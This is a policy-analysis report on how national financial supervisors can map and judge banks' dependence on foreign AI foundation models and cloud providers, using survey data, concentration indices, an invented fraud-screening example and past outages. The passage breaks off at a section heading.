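# Supervising foreign AI models in national financial infrastructure

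## Foreign AI models in finance and who has power over them

Banks, insurers and payment companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen payments for fraud, answer customers, read documents and write software. Some of that work now runs on foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that other companies use to build many different products. In most countries, the companies that train the leading foundation models are foreign, and usually American. The financial supervisor, the public authority that licenses and oversees banks and payment companies, is therefore accountable for services that could fail because of a decision made by a company it does not license.

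Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models chose the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) because such a model is central but incomplete, since it must still be adapted to a particular task. The paper also warns that every adapted version inherits the defects of the underlying model. Two banks using different software from different vendors can therefore make the same mistake on the same day if both products are built on the same model.

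### The layers of supply

A foundation model sits in the middle of a chain of suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, divides this chain into five layers in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025): specialised chips, computing infrastructure (mostly cloud services, which rent out computers in large data centres), training data, foundation models, and the applications that people use. Training data is used before a model goes on sale, so a supervisor who wants to know what could stop a service can mostly focus on the other four layers. A chip shortage disrupts services over months, whereas a cloud or model outage disrupts them immediately.

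Each layer has few suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, finds that every model at the frontier of capability since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, finds that the world's seven most valuable AI firms are all American and that many of the giants operate in most or all of the layers. A bank that rents its computers from one of these companies and its model from a seemingly separate supplier may be dealing with two firms that have a stake in each other, or with two parts of the same firm.

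### Four ways a model enters a financial firm

The most direct way for a bank to use a foreign foundation model is to contract with its developer, the company that trains the model and decides who may use it. The bank's software sends requests and receives answers through an API, an interface to a model that runs on someone else's computers. Under this arrangement, the developer keeps nearly all the power over the model.

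A foreign developer can change the model a bank is using, though seldom overnight. Developers sell dated versions of their models, and a customer can stay on one version until the developer retires it. Developers also change the settings and services that come with a model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists three settings for controlling the randomness of a model's answers that the company's newest API version rejects. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. After 6 January 2027, even active customers cannot start new training. A bank that had tuned a model on its own fraud cases could keep using it until OpenAI retired the base model, but could not retrain it as fraudsters changed their methods.

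The developer may also see the data. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain customers' prompts and the model's answers, for up to 30 days. Customers who want no retention need OpenAI's approval, and the company reserves the right to withdraw this option for particular models when it investigates severe risks. OpenAI offers to store customers' content locally in Britain, Japan, Canada and four other countries, but not to process it there, so a payment record stored in London may still be sent abroad for processing.

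The developer can also retire the model, after which requests to it fail. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, but its schedule shows only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with notice on 14 October 2026 and shutdown on 14 January 2027. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice.

Many firms instead reach the same models through a cloud company they already use. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that the models run in accounts their developers cannot enter. This moves much, but not all, of the power from the developer to the cloud company. Some developers make human review of customers' content a condition of access. AWS's *Data retention* lists three recent Anthropic models with this condition.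 AWS keeps their prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them, but does not pass them to Anthropic. A bank whose settings forbid any retention cannot use those models unless it has an exemption.

The cloud company also sets its own retirement dates. AWS gives six months' notice for most models and 45 days for others, according to its *Model lifecycle*, while one OpenAI model follows OpenAI's own terms. During the notice period, an existing customer may lose access after 15 days without using the model, which could cut off a bank that keeps an old model in reserve for emergencies. AWS may also suspend a customer's access to any model for breaking its terms or not answering its enquiries, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model at shorter notice if it turns out to have security or compliance problems.

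A model can also reach a bank inside a vendor's product, such as fraud screening or customer-service software that calls a foundation model in the background. The vendor is then a third party, which supplies the bank directly, and the model's developer is a subcontractor, which supplies the vendor and may have no contract with the bank. The vendor picks the model and can replace it. The bank's data passes through the vendor to whoever runs the model, and any of these companies can interrupt the service. For example, Make, which sells software for automating office tasks, told its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using either of two Claude models would fail after that date unless they chose a replacement. Anthropic had given 62 days' notice, but a vendor's customers get only the days that remain when the vendor tells them. Unlike Make's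 customers, a bank that buys a finished fraud score often cannot see which model is being used.

A bank's remaining option is to download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, and run it on its own computers. Nobody outside the bank can then alter the model, turn it off or read the bank's data. But the bank needs its own hardware and engineers, and must find and fix defects that the developer would otherwise have handled. If the bank rents cloud machines instead, the cloud company can cut off the service, though the bank can move the model elsewhere.

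The bank must usually accept a somewhat weaker model as well. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber capabilities in October 2026. That gap is modest and may not matter for sorting suspicious payments. The example also shows that an open-weight model can be as foreign as any other. The bank escapes the developer's continuing control, but it still depends on choices the developer made in training, in which the bank had no part.

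### Where a model becomes critical

Financial infrastructure is critical when many firms rely on it, no substitute is ready, and a failure reaches people who never dealt with the firm that failed. An AI assistant that writes a bank's advertisements is not critical, because losing it affects only that bank. Payment systems are critical because wages, rents and shop purchases pass through them. So are settlement systems, which complete trades by exchanging securities for money, and the largest banks, whose troubles spread to the banks that lend to them. Market data is also critical because traders and risk managers across the market act on the same prices, so a wrong or missing feed misleads all of them at once.

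In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board judged that financial institutions still made limited use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in their critical functions. That assessment is now a year old, and a model can matter to a payment system without being part of it. Instant payments, for example, reach the recipient within seconds and are hard to recover, so fraud checks have to happen first. If the checks stop, suspicious payments either stop too or go through unchecked.

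A hypothetical example with invented figures shows how the dependence can arise. People in a country make 10 million instant payments a day. Simple rules flag 2% of them, or 200,000, for reasons such as a large sum going to a new recipient. Three vendors screen the flagged payments for the country's banks. Their market shares are 45%, 35% and 20%, or 90,000, 70,000 and 40,000 payments a day.

The two larger vendors call the same foreign foundation model, which therefore screens 160,000 flagged payments a day, four-fifths of the total. On an ordinary day, it clears 95% of these and leaves 8,000 for human reviewers, who can handle 10,000. The banks chose among competing vendors, and two of those vendors happened to choose the same model, so nobody planned this concentration.

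### How far a supervisor's power reaches

The supervisor in the invented country can demand documents from any of its banks, question the managers, order changes, impose fines and, as a last resort, withdraw the licence. These powers come with the licence and apply to the banks, insurers, payment companies and market operators that need one. Software vendors and model developers normally don't need a financial licence. Even where a law covers a foreign company, a state's officials ordinarily cannot search an office or compel testimony in another state without that state's consent.

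Supervisors are left with three kinds of leverage. They have the most practice with leverage over regulated firms. They can forbid a bank to use a supplier unless the contract provides for audits, adequate notice and help in moving to another supplier. The bank then has to obtain those terms from a seller that may not need its business much. In the invented example, the bank has to get the terms from the vendor, which has to get them from the developer, and either may refuse. A supervisor that insists on terms no developer will sign has in effect banned the model. That may be the right decision, but the supervisor should make it deliberately.

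Newer laws give authorities leverage over suppliers that have no financial licence. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and the UK's critical third parties regime allow authorities to place a supplier under direct oversight if its failure could harm the financial system, though its offices, engineers and records may still be abroad.

Supervisors and central banks also buy AI services themselves, and as customers they can question developers and refuse to sign. They spend much less than the banks they oversee, so this is probably the weakest of the three sources of leverage unless the rest of the government buys on the same terms. Negotiating also shows the supervisor's staff first-hand what a developer will agree to in a contract.

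### What changes without a domestic developer

Courts in a leading developer's home country have authority over the parent company, its directors and its documents. In other countries, the developer may have only a sales subsidiary, which can truthfully tell a court that it holds no training records and cannot alter the model.

A supervisor with no major AI developer nearby can also hire few people who know from experience how a large model came to behave as it does. Most of these people work for the companies that build the models. Industry produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, and the makers of several of the largest no longer disclose training code, model size or the amount of training data. Small countries need not lack AI talent in general, since Stanford HAI reports that Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head in the world.

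A developer must obey the law of its home state, including an order to stop serving certain customers or countries. Foreign supervisors have the least say in this case, and the notice periods described above offer little protection and are at their weakest. OpenAI's promise of six months' notice does not apply where "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", and obeying a government order is plainly a matter of compliance.

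Most countries are in this position. Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025 gives the United States 50, China 30 and South Korea 5, with one each for Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. The count comes from a hand-picked, incomplete database, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. AI firms are only a little more spread out. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) identifies 1,246 AI-producing firms worth more than $500 million, with nearly 700 in the United States, around 250 in China, 59 in the euro area and 40 in the UK. Frost and colleagues suggest that smaller economies may do better to specialise, for instance in applications or fine-tuned models. That may be sound industrial policy, but it helps supervisors less, because a foreign company can still decide when the model behind a local product is withdrawn. OpenAI, for example, retires fine-tuned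 versions together with the model they come from.

The EU and the UK also depend on American models, but they have more leverage over suppliers than a small economy does. Their financial markets are so large that a developer or cloud company would lose substantial business by leaving, so it has a reason to answer their supervisors' questions even where no court could force it to. If a supervisor in a country of five million people imposes the same rules, the supplier may leave the market rather than comply.

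## Finding where foreign models are used

A supervisor cannot judge its country's dependence on a foreign model until it knows which services use the model. Most supervisors do not yet know this. When the Financial Stability Board asked its members in early 2025 how they monitored AI, it received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on how widely financial firms used AI, but fewer than half did so every year and none did so more often. They most commonly asked how many AI applications a firm had and to what extent third parties had developed them. The answers help measure how widely firms use AI, but a supervisor also needs to know which services would stop if a particular model stopped working.

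### Drawing the map

The supervisor starts by asking each firm to list its AI systems. The Financial Stability Board suggests sorting them by financial activity, type of AI and importance, from critical operations down to low-risk internal tasks. The list should include ordinary software that contains AI, because a bank may have bought a fraud-screening product years ago and received a foundation model in a later update without anyone there thinking of it as a new AI system.

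The supervisor then links each system to a business service that customers or other firms rely on, such as instant payments. An entry such as "text classifier, operations department" is of little use. If the entry adds that the classifier sorts alerts before the bank releases a payment, the supervisor knows that an outage of a few minutes matters. Many banks have already done part of this work, because the Basel Committee, which sets global standards for bank supervision, expects them to map the internal and external connections behind their critical operations.

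Next, the bank traces the supply chain down to the model and its host. It asks the vendor which model the product calls, and whether the calls go to the developer, to a cloud company or to a copy on the vendor's own machines. The host needs its own entry, since it may not be the company that trained the model. Getting answers can take time. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that firms described contract negotiations with AI suppliers as slow.

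For each model, the supervisor records the exact version and the country of control. The address on the contract is a bad guide to the country of control. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) lists the four suppliers that Britain's Treasury has placed under direct oversight, including Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL and Microsoft Ireland Operations Ltd. A supervisor that sorted suppliers by registered office would count both as European. The supervisor should also record where the parent company is based, because that country's government can order the service to stop.

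The supervisor has to redo its map of foreign model use, because developers retire models so quickly that a year-old map probably lists some that no longer run. Requiring firms to complete a full inventory every year and report any change of model behind a critical service would keep the map usable without a monthly count of every chatbot.

In the invented country, tracing fraud-screening products to their underlying models raises the largest single dependency from 45% of flagged payments to 80%. Suppose the supervisor's register stops at the vendor. It lists three suppliers of fraud screening, the largest of which handles 90,000 of the 200,000 payments flagged each day, so the market looks reasonably competitive. The supervisor then has the banks ask their vendors which model each product calls, and the two largest vendors name the same foreign foundation model. Together, their products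 handle 160,000 flagged payments a day, all of which depend on a company that was not in the register.

A diligent bank would learn which model its own vendor uses, but not whether a competitor's vendor uses it too. Only someone who collects answers from all the banks can see the overlap, and the supervisor is the obvious candidate to do so.

### Comparing the tools

Supervisors have several ways to collect this information, and none does the whole job.

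| Tool | Cost | Coverage | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Moderate for both sides | Many kinds of firm, but often only volunteers | Months to run; often years between rounds |
| DORA register of information | High for firms to set up, lower to update | Every financial firm under DORA, but only its contracts | Up to a year |
| Incident reports | Low, since firms must report serious failures anyway | Only dependencies that have already failed | Hours or days after the failure |
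| Supervisory visits | High in skilled staff time | Few firms, in depth | Short for one firm, years for a whole sector |

A survey is the natural first step, and a short one may work best. One authority told the Financial Stability Board that its voluntary survey had a very high response rate because the questions were simple. Asking firms which service, vendor, model and host they use would give supervisors much of the information they need. Visits are then worthwhile at the few firms whose answers are alarming or inconsistent. In Britain, some of these conversations need no special inspection. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that supervisors there now treat AI as a core priority and discuss it regularly with firms.

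The EU has the closest thing to a permanent record of where financial firms use foreign models. Under DORA, every financial firm keeps a "register of information" on its technology contracts, and authorities collect the registers once a year. A 2024 European Commission regulation sets the format. For each contract, the firm enters the supplier and its parent company, the kind of service, the business function it supports, and the countries where the supplier stores and processes data. For services that support critical or important functions, the firm also states how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether an exit plan exists, and which subcontractors could interrupt the service if they failed.

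In theory, a bank in the EU should already have listed in its register a model developer whose failure would stop its fraud checks. But the register's fixed list of technology services has no entry for AI, and there is no field for the name or version of a model. A contract for a foundation model through a cloud company can look much like any other cloud contract. The bank can list only the subcontractors it knows about, so the supervisor still has to question vendors. The register is still a good place to start, because the supervisor can use it to see which vendors to ask about and which functions would suffer if a vendor failed.

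The Financial Stability Board also proposes indicators for authorities to track, some of which measure dependence directly. These include the share of AI applications that third parties supply, the share that use pre-trained models such as foundation models, the number of critical services that rely on one provider or a group of connected providers, and the number of systemically important firms that use third-party AI in critical operations. The list also includes the level of exposure to AI services in particular countries. This is close to what a supervisor in a country without its own AI developer most needs, but it is among the hardest indicators to compute because it requires every step of the map.

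Where direct figures are missing, the Board suggests proxies such as patent applications, job advertisements and technology spending. These are too coarse to show where foreign models are used. For example, the largest American banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years, but that figure does not show which models check payments. Proxies are, however, cheap to collect, and some are updated often. The US Census Bureau publishes survey results on firms' use of AI every two weeks. Public rankings of models by price and performance are more useful because they give a rough idea of how many substitutes exist.

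Several gaps remain even for authorities that follow this advice. Few try to measure how critical an AI service is, and those that do tend to rely on the firms' own judgement. Their surveys generally leave out the AI suppliers. The Board found little evidence that anyone was examining in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service, and it knew of no direct measure of whether firms with similar models behave alike in markets.

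### What British firms report

Some of the richest public evidence comes from Britain, where the central bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, survey firms on AI every two years. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey. Participation was voluntary, and the questionnaire opened in July 2026 and closed on 31 July (Berchem, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026). The regulators published the results on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports 196 respondents, of whom 105 completed the full survey, including detailed questions on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with some independence).

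The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), had 118 respondents. The regulators warn that the surveys differ in scope and in who answered, which limits comparison. With that caution, the main figures, as DIGIT and Wraight report them for 2026, are these:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
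| Third-party systems, as a share of all AI systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality systems, as a share of all AI systems | – | 16% | 7% |
| Third-party systems, as a share of high-materiality systems | – | 35% | 53% |

Materiality is the firm's own rating of how much a system matters, for instance to its customers, its decisions or its solvency. The last row should interest supervisors most, because it shows that a third-party system was about as likely as an in-house one to receive a high rating in 2024, but nearly 1.8 times as likely by 2026. Some of this shift may come from large firms building many minor tools, which would make in-house systems look less important on average. The ten firms with the most systems account for 43% of the total, so a few big banks can change these percentages substantially. But the number of high-materiality systems rose between the surveys, even though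 they fell as a share of all systems, and third parties now supply a larger proportion of them.

Firms know much less about the systems they buy than about those they develop. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party systems, against 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. A supervisor that questions banks about where they use foreign models will therefore mostly get information that vendors chose to give the banks.

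The survey is also a poor guide to which developers matter. In 2024 firms named their top three suppliers of models, and the three most common names made up 44% of the answers, up from 18% in 2022. These figures count mentions, so a company whose model runs one office chatbot counts as much as a company whose model checks every payment. The regulators publish only anonymised totals, which is reasonable, but a foreign supervisor cannot use them to identify the companies and visit them.

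Smaller countries are probably more dependent than Britain. The Financial Stability Board reports that surveys by FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, found many smaller institutions relied entirely on outside providers for their AI applications. In FINMA's 2024 survey, more than 90% of the institutions using AI had generative chatbots from AI firms.

### Foundation models in payments

Most surveys count AI of every kind, which makes it harder to find out how far payments depend on foundation models. A third of the respondents to the Bank of England's 2024 survey used AI to detect fraud, and another 31% expected to within three years. Much of this AI probably did not use foundation models. The most common technique in the survey was gradient boosting, with 32% of all uses. It combines many small decision trees, and a bank can train it on its own transactions. Foundation models accounted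 for 17% of uses, and firms rated only 12% of those as highly material, or about 2% of all reported uses.

That was two years ago, and generative AI alone now makes up 56% of reported systems, according to DIGIT. The best evidence of live use is in customer service. Klarna, a Swedish bank known for letting shoppers pay later, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month. Of the British firms that completed the full 2026 survey, 16% used agents for automated communication with customers, and 34% either did so or planned to.

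Fraud screening also has live systems, though the descriptions need careful reading. techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026) describes agents that detect fraud in real time in contact centres and says they are "not pilots", but techUK is a trade body for technology companies and has an interest in saying so. A system in a contact centre also probably assesses callers and conversations rather than every payment that passes through the bank. Stripe, an American payment company, announced in 2025 that a model trained on tens of billions of transactions had raised its detection of one kind of card fraud against large merchants from 59% to 97%. Stripe calls it a foundation model, although it was trained on payment records rather than broad data. Other accounts are too vague to classify. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's briefing *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) mentions AI models that pick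 out unusual electronic-money transactions in real time, but doesn't specify what sort of models they are.

Evidence on sanctions screening, where a bank compares the names on a payment with official lists, is even thinner. A foundation model could plausibly help decide whether a near match is the same person. Risk and compliance departments, which often run this screening, obtained 64% of their AI systems from third parties in 2024, and they accounted for 11% of the foundation-model uses that firms rated highly material. Neither figure separates sanctions screening from the departments' other work, so supervisors will have to ask firms which models they use for it.

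Banks also use foundation models to write and repair software, and coding agents are among the most widely deployed kinds of agent in the British survey. Once a model has helped to repair a payment system, the system runs without it, so losing the model would delay the next repair but would not stop payments that day. Supervisors should still record this use, because a bank that has let its own programmers go may face a long delay.

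So far, agents start few payments by themselves. No more than 9% of respondents used agents for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments or executing trades, or expected to within the next year, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover only agents that financial firms deploy. If a customer's shopping assistant runs on a foreign model and pays with a stored card, the bank may see only an ordinary card payment.

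### Where the map goes wrong

The most obvious place for a foreign model to go unnoticed is inside vendor software. In 2024, British firms put embedded or "hidden" models among the three risks they expected to grow most over the next three years. A vendor may not disclose which model it uses because it regards the choice as a trade secret or fears that customers would go straight to the developer.

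Outages can reveal where foreign models are used. If six banks with different vendors report slow fraud scores in the same hour, the supervisor has good reason to suspect that the vendors share a supplier. The same idea has been applied to markets in a 2024 paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, cited by the Financial Stability Board. It found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. Investors evidently relied on the chatbot, and the researchers could detect this without asking them. Supervisors can use this method only after a failure has occurred.

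A register built from contracts will miss open-weight models, because an engineer can download one in an afternoon without signing or paying for anything. The Board warns that pre-trained models often involve no formal contract but still expose the firm to a third party's mistakes. To find these models, the supervisor should ask the bank's technology staff rather than its purchasing department. The staff who run the servers can search them for model files, and a bank that controls what its engineers install should already have a list.

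The definition of "third-party" can also hide foreign models. The Board found that some firms that modify a bought-in model call the result third-party, while others call it their own. The 2024 British survey counted a system as third-party if an outside company did most of its development or deployment, so a bank that wrote its own fraud software around an American model could truthfully have answered "in-house".

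In the 2026 figures, generative systems are 56% of the total and third-party systems are 39%, so at least 17% of all systems must be generative but not third-party. Very few banks can afford to train a large generative model. Most of those systems presumably run on a model that somebody else trained, so the true share of AI that depends on an outside developer is well above 39%.

Survey results depend as much on which firms are asked as on how the questions are worded. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which 21% of firms in finance and property had adopted AI, alongside the figure of about 75% from the Bank of England and the FCA. Large firms adopt AI much more readily than small ones, so a survey that includes many large banks will produce the higher figure. A sample weighted towards large firms is not a serious problem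 for mapping critical services, provided that it also includes the small specialist firms on which the large ones rely.

Finally, a correct map can go out of date without anyone at the bank noticing. A contract for fraud scores may specify speed and accuracy but let the vendor choose the model. Suppose that in the invented country, a week after the supervisor collects the year's registers, the smallest vendor, with 40,000 flagged payments a day, moves to the same foreign model as its two competitors. Each bank keeps the same vendor and contract and gets much the same scores. All 200,000 daily flagged payments now depend on one developer, but the supervisor's records will show 160,000 until it collects the next year's registers.

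## Judging how much depends on one provider

A supervisor that maps its banks' use of foreign models will probably find more dependencies than its staff can follow up. To rank them, it needs to know how many firms share each supplier, how vital the service is, and how quickly the firms could replace the supplier. The Financial Stability Board calls these concentration, criticality and substitutability.

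Judging dependence on one provider requires knowing how many firms use its service, how vital the service is to them, and how quickly they could switch to another supplier. If every bank in a country used the same model to draft job advertisements, concentration would be complete, but an outage would hardly matter. A model that checks payments at one small bank may be vital to that bank and irrelevant everywhere else. Even a shared and vital service is tolerable if the firms can switch to another supplier before anyone notices a disruption.

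In the invented country, the fraud checks do badly on all three counts. The foreign model screens 160,000 of the 200,000 payments flagged each day, and an outage would cause harm almost at once. If the model stopped for a day, human reviewers could check 10,000 of its payments, and the other 150,000 would have to wait or go through unchecked. There is also little to switch to. The smallest vendor uses a different model, but to cover for the others it would have to screen 200,000 payments a day, five times its usual 40,000, mostly for banks that are not its customers. If only the largest vendor failed, through some fault of its own, the other two together would have to go from 110,000 payments a day to 200,000, less than double.

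### The Herfindahl index

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. With shares in percent, it runs from almost zero, for a market of many very small suppliers, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight. One supplier with 40% of a market adds 1,600 points, while four suppliers with 10% each add 400 in total.

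The three fraud-screening vendors in the example have shares of 45%, 35% and 20%, so their index is 2,025 + 1,225 + 400 = 3,650. The two models have shares of 80% and 20%, so their index is 6,400 + 400 = 6,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally large suppliers that would produce the same index. The country has the equivalent of 2.7 equally large suppliers of fraud screening, but only 1.5 of the models those vendors use.

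The 2023 American merger guidelines treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so even the vendor figure is high. But competition authorities use the index to judge whether sellers could raise prices, and vendors that compete on price can still all stop working at the same time.

The index leaves out much that matters to a financial supervisor. It would be 6,800 whatever the two models were used for and however long the banks needed to change suppliers. It also depends on what the supervisor counts. If both models ran in one cloud company's data centres, the index for hosting would be 10,000. If the smallest vendor then moved to its competitors' model, the index for models would also rise to 10,000, while the index for vendors stayed at 3,650. The 160,000 payments that make up 80% of one market are only 1.6% of the 10 million instant payments that people make each day.

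The index also treats every supplier as independent. It counts two developers in the same country as two, although one government order could stop both, and it does the same for two models with the same blind spot. A single figure for a whole financial sector is likely to mislead. A supervisor can reduce these problems by calculating the index for each critical service and each layer of supply, and watching for changes.

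### How concentrated the cloud is

Banks have rented cloud computing for much longer than they have used foundation models, so most evidence on shared suppliers is about cloud providers. Some of the best evidence covers the largest banks in the euro area. Their supervisor, the European Central Bank (ECB), has collected their outsourcing registers every year since 2022, according to its *Outsourcing register* (2024).

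The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) analyses the registers for the end of 2023. Half of what the banks spent on critical outside services went to 30 suppliers. Of the critical functions outsourced to other companies, 82% were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, up from 80% a year earlier. For 95% of these hard-to-move functions, the bank could not easily take the work back either. Multiplying the two figures gives about 78% as the share of critical functions outsourced to other companies that banks could not easily move or take back.

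Yet the 30 suppliers might add little to the Herfindahl index. If they split their half of the budget equally, each would have a share of 1.7%, and together they would add 83 points out of 10,000. The real split is uneven, so they add more than that. But calculating the index across all critical spending treats cash handling and cloud storage as one market, although a bank can't replace a failed cloud provider with a cash-handling firm.

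The banks' dependence on cloud services was growing. Nearly all had cloud contracts for critical functions, and their average cloud spending had risen by 13.5% in a year to about €57 million. The average outsourcing contract involved four subcontractors. Suppliers outside the EU held 27% of critical technology contracts, up from 22%. The ECB appears to classify contracts by where the service is provided from, so the share held by foreign-controlled suppliers is probably higher.

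When the Bank of England asked firms in 2024 to name their top three suppliers of cloud services for AI, three companies made up 73% of the answers, somewhat less than in 2022. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on a worldwide survey that ran from October 2025 to January 2026. Of the 340 financial firms that answered its question about cloud suppliers, 46% used AWS, 29% Microsoft and 24% Google, and many used more than one. Both surveys count how many firms named each supplier, not how much work the supplier does for them.

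### What happened when shared suppliers failed

AWS had its most prominent recent failure on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that updates the internet addresses of a database service in Northern Virginia. Several copies of this program run so that the failure of one does no harm. That night, one copy ran unusually slowly and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left no address at all. Programs that tried to connect to the database failed, including many of AWS's own services.

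Engineers restored the database in just under three hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. During the failure, the system that manages AWS's servers lost contact with many of them, and the backlog then overwhelmed it. Machines already running kept running, but customers could not reliably start new ones until the afternoon, Pacific time. Some customers in other parts of the world could not sign in because their sign-in requests went through Virginia. For the first three hours, customers could not open a support case.

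The outage reached financial firms on three continents. Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025) lists the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the stockbroker Robinhood and the payment app Venmo. In Britain, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble, and The Independent cites 6,925 reports about Lloyds on Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about faults. Customers of the Australian bank ANZ had problems on and off for much of the day, according to Retail Banker International. Complaints roughly indicate how many people noticed an outage, but they are a poor measure of how many payments failed.

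In July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. A supervisor that mapped only cloud contracts would have missed this dependency, because the failure started in a security product, not in a cloud. The affected banks shared only that product, much as the two vendors in the invented country share only a model.

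On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the strikes as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure and reports significant disruption to financial services.

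The link to particular banks is less certain. Emirates NBD, Emirates Islamic, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank all had temporary interruptions to digital services, but The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) describes the cause as unclear. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank blamed a region-wide IT disruption without naming AWS, according to GDN Online's *Amazon cloud unit's data centres in Bahrain, UAE damaged in drone strikes*. The damage very likely contributed, but problems with telephone and internet networks may also have affected the banks' customers.

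The lasting damage is easier to establish. At the end of April, AWS still expected repairs in the UAE to take several months, and its status page listed 37 services there as disrupted (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) adds that the company's Bahrain region was effectively offline after damage to several zones. Cloud companies build zones to fail separately and advise customers to spread their work across them. This helps against a fire or a power cut, but much less against an enemy that knows where the data centers are and can attack several of them.

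The strikes also showed that a rule protecting data from foreign governments can leave all the copies within range of the same missiles. The UAE had strict rules about keeping bank customers' data in the country. By 10 March, its central bank had given banks short-term permission to move some data abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). A supervisor that wants to protect data from both foreign governments and missiles could let banks keep an encrypted copy abroad before a crisis, instead of issuing permits during one.

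### Measured losses and modelled ones

Estimates of what such failures cost vary enormously, largely because some analysts add up reported losses and others model them. Parametrix, which monitors and insures against cloud outages, modelled the losses from the July failure in *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024). It estimated that the failure cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, of which banks lost $1.15 billion.

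HSBC reported that the same event had little effect on its customers. CrowdStrike's update affected the bank's servers for 38 hours, but none of its customer channels, and only 40 customers felt any effect, according to GRIP's *Major UK banks had 803 hours of outages*. One bank's luck or good preparation does not refute an estimate for hundreds of companies, but it shows that server downtime can be a bad measure of harm.

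The EU now collects loss figures directly from financial firms, which must report every major technology incident and its cost under DORA. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) covers 3,383 such incidents. Firms reported a cost of zero or less than €1,000 for about half of them and left the field blank for another 15%. The authorities suspect that some firms filled in the form incorrectly, for instance by omitting staff time. The reported losses are therefore probably too low, and they exclude losses to anyone other than the reporting firm.

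A bank that cannot send payments harms other banks that were counting on the money, even if they have never dealt with its supplier. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee modelled this in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2022), using payments between American banks. They supposed that a cyberattack left one bank able to receive payments for a day but unable to send any. When the victim was one of the five most active banks, the shortage spread to 38% of the network on average. If the other banks held on to their own money in response, the missing payments came to more than two and a half times the country's daily GDP. The researchers also warn that a shared supplier can connect banks that otherwise have little to do with each other.

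Kotidis and Schreft (2022), in *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability*, used confidential daily data to study the effects of a real cyberattack that disabled a technology supplier to American banks for several days. The supplier's customers sent fewer payments, even though the Federal Reserve kept its payment system open longer for them. Other banks therefore received less than they expected, but they made up the difference from their reserves or by borrowing, and the disruption spread no further.

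The real attack began like the modelled one but ended much sooner, because banks had money in reserve and the central bank helped. We can't conclude from one episode that a larger supplier's failure would turn out as well. But the practical lesson for a supervisor in a small country is that longer opening hours for the payment system and ready central bank loans can limit the harm from a foreign supplier's failure without the supplier's consent.

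### Fewer failures against joint failures

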